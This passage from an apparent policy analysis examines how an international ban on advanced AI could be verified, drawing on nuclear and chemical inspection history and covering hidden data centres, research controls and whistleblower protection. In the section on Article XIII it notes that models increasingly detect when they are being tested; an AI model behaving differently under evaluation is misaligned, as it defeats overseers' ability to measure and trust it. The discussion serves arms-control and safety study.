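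Intelligence services had missed most of the programme too. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. The largest calutron plant, at Tarmiya, was visible to satellites, but analysts did not realise what it was.

### North Korea

The IAEA was more suspicious in North Korea a year later. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a 1990 experiment that produced about 90 grams, far less than a bomb needs. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories. Plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes any accumulated americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. The samples indicated several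 separations over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

American satellites had meanwhile photographed what looked like two undeclared waste stores near the plant. Samples from them would have helped the IAEA work out how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's head, asked for a special inspection, which the standard safeguards agreement lets the agency request at undeclared sites. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. The United States showed its satellite pictures to the IAEA's board, which backed Blix. North Korea still refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty.

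Inspectors had caught the deception within months by analyzing specks of dust, but they never got the samples they wanted and could not find out how big the lie was. The IAEA is not known to have requested a special inspection of an unwilling country since.

### Syria

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month to avert American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By mid-2014 ships had carried the last of them abroad. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), other countries have since destroyed all of these chemicals, and inspectors have confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed.

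But the declaration was false. From 2014 OPCW staff listed 26 gaps and contradictions in it, some involving large quantities of possible weapons. Twelve years later they had resolved seven. Syrian government forces used sarin again in 2017, including in Khan Shaykhun, three years after Syria had supposedly given up its stockpile. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office in the organisation (OPCW 2025), but Syria still did not produce a complete declaration.

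Inspectors made progress only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government offered to help. They had information suggesting that more than 100 places, besides the 26 declared ones, might have been part of the programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

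In June Syria added a production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and an ingredient for nerve agents to its declaration. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting, records that inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs in August, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. In late November *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reported the destruction of a first missile.

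The OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete its declaration first, but in November 2025 the members let the council take partial progress into account. This was probably sensible, since the new government was cooperating and could not easily complete the declaration. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect it ever to be fully accurate. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one site near Aleppo, and Israel had bombed other sites after Assad fell.

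In both Iraq and Syria, inspectors learned the truth only after the government that had deceived them lost a war. An AI treaty cannot rely on the United States or China losing a war.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1997, IAEA members responded to Iraq and North Korea by approving the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can make with the agency. A country that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there inspecting. Under these rules, Iraq could not have relied on keeping inspectors out of the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can also take samples, and can ask to visit places elsewhere in the country to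 settle questions about the country's declaration.

The agency makes around a hundred or more of these visits, which it calls complementary access, in a typical year. They are common partly because the agency's own staff can request one without accusing a country of cheating, often just to confirm a detail, and no government has to say publicly that it suspects another.

The protocol still has large gaps:

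- It is voluntary. About 140 states had one in force by mid-2025, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt did not, and Iran had stopped applying its version in 2021.
- Away from nuclear sites, inspectors need a specific question to resolve, so they cannot search a country at random. If the host cannot give access to such a place, it can offer to answer the question in another way.
- An office where engineers design a bomb on computers may contain no nuclear material for inspectors to find.
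- The American version lets the United States keep inspectors out for national security reasons.

The American exception does little harm to the nuclear treaty because the treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. A similar exception in an AI ban would exempt one of the two countries that most need checking.

The MIRI draft has no close equivalent of complementary access for undeclared buildings. A government with a concern can demand an explanation from another government, which must give one within five days. The first government can then ask for a challenge inspection. An intermediate step would be useful. For example, if a warehouse suddenly started using ten times as much electricity, the secretariat could send two people to look at it without involving either government's leaders.

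### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a power that the IAEA lacked in North Korea, because the host cannot refuse a challenge inspection. Once inspectors reach the border, the host has up to 108 hours to let them into the area they want to search. They can monitor the area's exits while they wait, and then have 84 hours to search. The OPCW has practised challenge inspections, but no government has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

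Governments have not requested these inspections even when they suspected violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty without asking for an inspection there, and nobody asked for one in Syria during the decade when Assad's government was hiding its bombs. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France instead fired missiles at three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the United States did not send inspectors first if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

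One likely reason is that the accuser fears inspectors will find nothing. Including the 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive, a host has about five days to remove evidence, and a clean report would make the accuser look dishonest and the accused look innocent. A request may also reveal what a spy or satellite has seen. The accused country can also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's military bases.

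Governments also have easier options than requesting a challenge inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW treated many early failures to carry out the treaty as administrative problems and offered help, partly to avoid political hostility. For Syria, the OPCW created special teams to study the declaration and investigate attacks. These teams found a great deal but depended on the Syrian government for access to its sites. Each year without a challenge inspection probably also makes the first request look more drastic.

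The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some countries from cheating even if nobody ever requests one, but it did not deter Assad. A yearly quota of visits that need no vote, like the one in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, would make requests less dramatic, because a visit would not imply that anyone had evidence of cheating.

### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, either a government's request or the secretariat's own analysis could lead the council to consider a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the first accusation. Once the United States and China had both agreed to the inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving it.

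Twenty-four hours' notice is probably too short for an operator to empty a large site. An H100 server with eight chips weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 100,000 chips would weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, or 80 lorry loads. The operator could erase a model in minutes, but would still have thousands of servers that it had no right to keep there. Biological weapons inspectors lack this advantage, because the equipment they find may be legal. But servers holding 1,000 chips would weigh only 16 tonnes and fit on one large lorry. For a site of that size, the right to search departing vehicles would help only if officials were nearby before the host heard about the inspection.

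Both the requesting country and the host must approve the inspectors. The draft requires the secretariat to keep lists of approved people but doesn't say whether a host can still reject someone on the list once an inspection is coming. If so, the host could use up the 24 hours arguing about names. The chemical treaty avoids this by letting countries strike inspectors off the list in advance but not after learning of an inspection.

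The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country means that inspectors must already have a good idea where to look. Suppose there are 200 suspect buildings in a country, one of them hides a data centre, and nobody knows which. If inspectors choose 20 at random each year, their chance of finding it is

20 ÷ 200 = 10% in one year, and

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% in five years.

The five-year figure assumes that inspectors choose again from all 200 buildings every year, because the violator could move its chips into a building they had already searched. If the chips stayed where they were and inspectors never repeated a visit, the chance of finding them would rise to 50%.

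| Suspect buildings, one of them real | Chance of finding it in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 50% | 97% |
| 200 | 10% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 5% |

A tip that cut the list from 200 buildings to 40 would help as much as raising the limit from 20 inspections to 100. Inspectors might also have to act quickly, because a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Random inspections would have less than a 1% chance of finding it in that time. They might still deter a cautious government that planned to keep a site for many years, but inspectors would need a tip while the violator was still collecting chips or building the site to stop a quick violation.

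### How far can inspectors rely on intelligence?

Inspectors therefore depend on intelligence, which was badly wrong about Iraq twice. Western agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and before the 2003 invasion they described weapons programmes that did not exist. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* cites an American commission that later called the agencies "dead wrong". In the months before the invasion, UN inspectors had followed up some of the agencies' tips and found no banned weapons, and the IAEA had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were closer to the truth than the agencies, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

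A tip is most useful when inspectors can check it independently, as in North Korea, where laboratory samples and satellite pictures came from different sources and both pointed to hidden plutonium. Under the MIRI draft, most intelligence would come from the American and Chinese governments, and each would have reasons to exaggerate the other's violations and play down its own. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the secretariat its own spying service, which they say would be unprecedented. The secretariat would still need analysts who could test a claim against the chip register, electricity records and commercial satellite images before inspectors used one of their 20 visits.

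### What a hidden data centre would leave behind

Enrichment plants release microscopic particles of uranium, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them how far someone enriched the material, sometimes years after the work stopped. Data centres leave no comparable trace, so if a violator removed the chips in time, inspectors would find cables, transformers and cooling equipment that might have served a legal business. But data centres use much more electricity than enrichment plants. A modern centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might need only about 0.1 megawatts (MW), a hundredth of what 10,000 H100-equivalents use.

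| Trace | Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | Data centre, 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | uranium dust, detectable for years | none that would reveal AI training |
| Electricity | about 0.1 MW | about 10 MW |
| Heat | little, easy to mistake for an ordinary workshop | large cooling towers or chillers |
| Purchases | special metals, motors and electronics | AI chips, fast memory, network and cooling equipment |

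*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the best public estimates of what outsiders could detect. It concludes that investigators could find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more by their cooling equipment, if nobody was trying to hide them. A site of 10,000 fits in about 2,000 square metres but may need a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have them. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

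The 10,000 figure comes from one test of software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software detected every site above 10 MW in the sample but none of the few smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for analysts to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other commercial customers use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

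A determined government could hide a larger site, perhaps underground or in a factory that already uses a lot of power. It might also generate the electricity itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW and points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors with electrical output on that scale. Baker and colleagues add that underwater data centres would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government made such efforts, although they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to conceal.

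Sites of that size could seriously undermine the ban. GPT-4's training run was far above the MIRI draft's limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents could match that run in about two months, and 100,000 could do so in six days.

Koopmanschap and Barten derive an upper bound from purchases. Public data tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million with no known owner. A single violator is very unlikely to have collected them all, but public records can't rule it out. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres holding only about 15% of the total, though it looked just for very large ones.

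The search should be hardest in the first years of a treaty, before hidden chips begin to wear out. But any newer chips a violator obtained would need less electricity for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, new chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need about 12 MW instead of 130 MW, barely above the level where satellite detection becomes unreliable. The MIRI draft bans research on more efficient chips partly for this reason.

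A less strict ban would be easier to police but would leave a smaller safety margin. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would permit training runs up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than nine months to exceed that limit, so inspectors would have more time to find the violator and could ignore most small sites.

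One of the best hiding places might be a declared data centre. A secret hall using 10 MW would stand out in the countryside, but at a site that legally used 300 MW it would add only about 3% to the electricity use and share the existing cooling towers. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that new data centres have no hidden rooms. For existing ones, inspectors would need the right to enter every building on the site, including those the owner said held no chips.

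## Controls on research

As AI methods improve, a hidden data centre can be smaller and so harder to find. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The research rules are among its most contentious, because they would make it illegal to discover, teach or publish certain ideas.

### Why limits on computation weaken

Developers improve AI with more computation, better data and better methods. If a government limits one of these, developers can put more effort into the others. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic made this point about a proposed voluntary limit on pre-training, warning that laboratories could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

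Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the most their draft allows. After *t* years, a developer could match it with 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP. That reaches 10²², the line below which nobody needs permission, when

3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Sixteen unregistered H100s could then finish the run in about a week. The council could keep lowering the limits, but not indefinitely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects limits on computation to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

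The threefold figure is now at the low end of published estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the fall at about sixfold a year, or ninefold for the most advanced models, although its estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold.

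Progress looks slower in small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public data and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

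| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Time for a 10²⁴ run to fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | small public models (from Patel and Han) | 7.3 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | the same, most advanced models | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | top of Barnett's range | 1.1 years |

The difference may arise partly because some inventions only help in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, a cap on training runs would itself slow improvements in methods, and the limits would last longer than the faster estimates suggest. But this finding relies on extrapolating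 from smaller experiments.

### Faster progress in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a sample of the company's own code. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

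Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so this does not mean that methods are improving seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then benefited from the delayed research and computing power all at once. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader indices of AI ability show no such break.

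Another METR investigation, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thinks AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, but its public report leaves out most of the evidence its investigators found most informative. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace. If they had previously cut the computation needed sixfold a year, they would now cut it about 90-fold or more, and a 10²⁴ run would fall to 10²² in about a year. A treaty might not allow that pace to continue, but its drafters should not assume that threefold is a cautious figure.

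Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A treaty could do the same. It would then not need to guess how fast methods improve, because a model that predicted text too well would break the limit however it was trained. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss misses the effects of later training. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Inspectors also could not measure the loss of a model they did not know existed.

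### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation needed
- ways to spread training across many sites, or to evade the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more generally capable. The article also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning if they might lead to superintelligence.

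A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted work into two categories. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and gave the division access. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. This wording is meant to stop people from splitting a project between countries. A company in one country could not hire a programmer in a second to run prohibited experiments on chips in a third, because all three governments would be responsible. The division could move the line between the two categories, but the council could veto the change.

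Under Article IX, each country would also need a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. For instance, a team trying to make weather forecasts cheaper might find a much better way to train language models, and would need a way to report it without publishing it or being imprisoned.

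### Checking researchers and their work

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working on closely related ones. A researcher in Paris might have to explain the past year's work to officials from both countries, perhaps with a French official watching. The Research Controls division could also track where such people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

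Monitoring AI researchers could be practical because few people can advance the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is too many to monitor. If officials interviewed 20,000 researchers a year, and each interview took two staff a full day including preparation, the work would need about 200 full-time staff.

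In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to such restrictions, and lists 28 ways to check on them, their employers and their computers. Several of these methods would prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | a small project leaves few traces |
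| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | staff could do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | review of training code and data, screening of inference | no help with undeclared chips |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | protecting algorithms, data and AI that can do research | cannot recall what has already leaked |

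Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, both well-established methods, to work best for detecting secret projects. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. For declared organisations, Scher prefers software that reads code and reports only suspected violations, because it would expose fewer secrets than a human reader. Inspectors would still need proof that the software had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

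One of the most useful checks would catch forbidden research when someone tried to use it. A group might discover a better method on a few hidden chips but need a large declared data centre to get the full benefit. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could notice an unfamiliar method. Such reviews would not stop a government that also had a large hidden site.

Article XIII adds tests of models that developers have trained legally. If nobody is using more computation or better methods, new models should be no more capable than older ones of the same size, so an unexplained improvement would suggest forbidden research. The tests cannot prove a violation, because researchers are poor at predicting what a given amount of training will produce and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Scher would treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate.

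### How far would a legal ban slow research?

Limits on chips would not stop most early experiments. Scher reports that Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or a total of about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation can do that much computation in under four days, and the MIRI draft lets anyone own twice as many without registering them. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

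The law would therefore have to discourage people from trying. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its former level, because most scientists obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls this estimate speculative, and it depends on whether people expect the authorities to catch violators.

If progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% would stretch the 4.2 years to 42, and cutting it to 1% would stretch them to 420. These estimates are probably too optimistic. In a simple model that Cotra uses, researchers' labour and computation for experiments are equally important, so progress depends on the square root of each. If labour fell to 10% and computation stayed the same, methods would still improve at 32% of the old pace, and the limit would last about 13 years. The table uses the square root for the shorter times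 and simple proportion for the longer ones.

| Fall in computation needed before the ban | Effort unchanged | Effort cut to 10% | Effort cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4.2 years | 13–42 years | 42–420 years |
| 6-fold a year | 2.6 years | 8–26 years | 26–260 years |
| 9-fold a year | 2.1 years | 7–21 years | 21–210 years |

Research controls could make a large difference even if they were only moderately effective. But a ban meant to last for decades would have to lower its limits from time to time, unless research effort fell close to 1%. The remaining effort might also be unusually productive. A secret government programme could keep some of the best researchers, and a single invention like the transformer could use up two years of the margin at once. On the other hand, researchers working in secret could not build on one another's results as they do now.

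### AI systems that do research

Scher's guess covers only human researchers, but AI now does a growing share of the work. Cotra estimates that AI has increased the useful labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the twelvefold increase its staff report informally. If the remaining 10% of researchers had the same help, they could do as much work as all of them did before, and the estimate would return to 4.2 years. If only 1% remained, they could do as much as 10% would without AI.

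A small secret group would probably get much less help from AI than Anthropic's researchers, who can use internal models and far more chips than such a group could hide, and can test many more ideas. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computation, but thinks such a shortage could still appear. A government with 10,000 hidden chips would be in a much better position than a group with 16.

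If AI could do the research entirely on its own, a violator would need only chips and a copy of the model. Interviews would be useless, and there might be no whistleblowers. Barnett therefore considers such a model catastrophically dangerous even if it could not cause harm directly, and wants governments to act before one exists. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

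Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and rejecting models that score too well on tests of AI research. Chips could also block unapproved models. None of these methods is reliable yet. Nobody can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and similar copy protection on films and music has a poor record. AI systems that do research would be easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect, because reading everything a model writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. But inspectors could monitor only models running on chips they knew about.

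### Earlier restrictions on research

The United States has restricted ideas before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", as lawyers call it, which means it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government then dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates the right to free speech.

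US secrecy law did not stop the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France from testing hydrogen bombs by 1968. Most other countries would have struggled to get the nuclear material even if they had known the design. Secrecy would matter more for AI, because a better method reduces the amount of hardware a violator needs.

American controls on encryption are a closer parallel, since they also covered software that people could copy. Until 1996 the government's export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP still spread worldwide over the internet after its release in 1991, and the government later relaxed most of the controls. Businesses wanted encryption for online trade, just as many would want better AI.

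Scientists sometimes accept limits more willingly when they help to write them. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments. Researchers largely followed the rules, which governments relaxed over the next several years as the work proved safer than many had feared. Researchers would need much more patience under an AI ban, which could last for most of their careers.

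Governments can also pay experts to work on something else. In 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less likely to consider it. This finding is encouraging, although the survey measured what scientists said rather than what they did. Russia left the centre in 2015, and its headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

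Grants like those given to Soviet weapons scientists would cost more for AI researchers. Those scientists had lost most of their income, so a modest grant could make a large difference, whereas leading AI researchers may earn millions of dollars. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. Many would probably accept less if their old work were illegal everywhere.

### Free inquiry, vague boundaries and harm to useful work

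Many scientists would object on principle to controls that punish people for publishing ideas and let foreign officials question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues dislike the controls too, but argue that unrestricted research would eventually force governments to either abandon the ban or monitor home computers. This argument is good if methods keep improving quickly in small training runs, but weaker if most improvements help only large ones, because inspectors could then rely more on watching large data centres. Scher also acknowledges that governments could misuse the controls for surveillance or political repression.

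Vague boundaries are a more practical problem. Article VIII forbids improvements that would "significantly" increase ability or "dramatically" reduce computation, but gives no numbers. Scher and colleagues would leave such questions to the Research Controls division, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. In the catalogue, Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban and concedes that it is hard to predict where a project will lead. A numerical rule would help only partly, because a reviewer who saw only a small experiment might approve a technique that saves far more computation at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient.

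Scher and colleagues expect "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within AI. The ban on better chips would also affect ordinary users. If computing per watt would otherwise grow 1.6-fold a year, then after five years data centres would use about ten times as much electricity for the same work as they would without the ban. A government might still accept the extra electricity use to keep secret data centres from getting easier to hide.

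Research on AI safety could suffer too, because some of it also makes models more capable. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and this technique also made chatbots much more useful. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to be honest and harmless as well as to write code and solve scientific problems. The Research Controls division could classify such work as controlled rather than prohibited, and let researchers continue in supervised laboratories without publishing every result. That would slow them down, since fewer outsiders could check or build on their findings. The ban on advanced AI is supposed to last until safety research succeeds, so it might have to last much longer if the division prohibited the work outright.

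## Whistleblower channels

Satellites and power meters may not detect a secret research project that needs only a few chips, but the people working on it know it exists. According to Scher, reporting channels are also easy to set up and hard for governments to misuse.

An electrician at a military base who notices a new hall full of AI chips needs a way to report it that her employer can't trace. Whoever receives the report has to judge whether she is right, ask her questions without exposing her, and get inspectors to the hall before anyone empties it. If her employer identifies her, she and her family will need protection. A photograph of a few serial numbers would help, because the secretariat could compare them with the chip register. If the register listed those chips as destroyed, the report would deserve attention even if it were anonymous.

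### Article X of the MIRI draft

Article X would protect anyone who "in good faith" gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It would cover employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report. People could report to the secretariat or to any member government.

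The secretariat would run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and each country would run a domestic channel connected to them. Anyone handling a report could reveal the source's identity only when strictly necessary. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, which the draft defines to include dismissal, violence, blacklisting, prosecution and cancelled visas. They would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, travel documents and help leaving safely.

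Secrecy contracts would be void wherever they prevented a protected report. AI companies have used such contracts. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

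Once a report arrived, the secretariat's Information Consolidation division would combine it with satellite images and other intelligence. The council could then ask for more information, propose a challenge inspection or drop the matter. The draft sets no deadline for this decision.

### When the violator controls the police

These protections should work fairly well against a private company. If a Canadian firm hid a cluster of chips, an employee could tell the Canadian authorities, who would have good reason to search the building and protect the source. The protections are much weaker against a government, because it controls the police, the courts and the border.

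Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects an informant whose own government retaliates. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, kidnapped him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the United States' mass surveillance programmes. The US government cancelled his passport while he was abroad, and he got stuck at a Moscow airport. He has lived in Russia since.

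The MIRI draft would make retaliation against a whistleblower a treaty violation. The council could respond by demanding extra monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions, but the United States and China could each veto a finding that they had retaliated.

The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. The secretariat must protect sources, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese site, the Chinese government would get a copy of the report. Even in an anonymous report, the details might identify the source if only thirty people knew about the site. The violator would also have time to move the chips. Drafters could exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, or delay sharing until inspectors had arrived.

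The engineer could go to the American embassy instead of the secretariat, since the draft also protects reports to another member government. Under ordinary Chinese law that would probably be espionage, and an American who told China about a classified project would face similar charges at home. Both governments would have to promise not to prosecute people for giving military secrets to their main rival. They might accept a narrower rule that protected only facts about chips, training runs and forbidden research, though a site's location could be a military secret.

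Inspectors could also disguise the reason for a visit. If the treaty let them make some visits without a vote, and they picked most of the buildings for those visits at random, a host could not tell which visits had followed a tip.

### Asylum

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" for reasons such as their political opinions. Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to make clear that it covers people persecuted for reporting AI violations. They also cite two American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise.

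Asylum is most useful to people who can already travel. Pasechnik, the Soviet biologist, defected during a business trip to France. A government running a secret AI project could forbid its staff to go abroad, or let them go only if their families stayed behind. Foreign suppliers and academics who knew something about the project would be easier to protect than the people who worked on it.

### Paying for information

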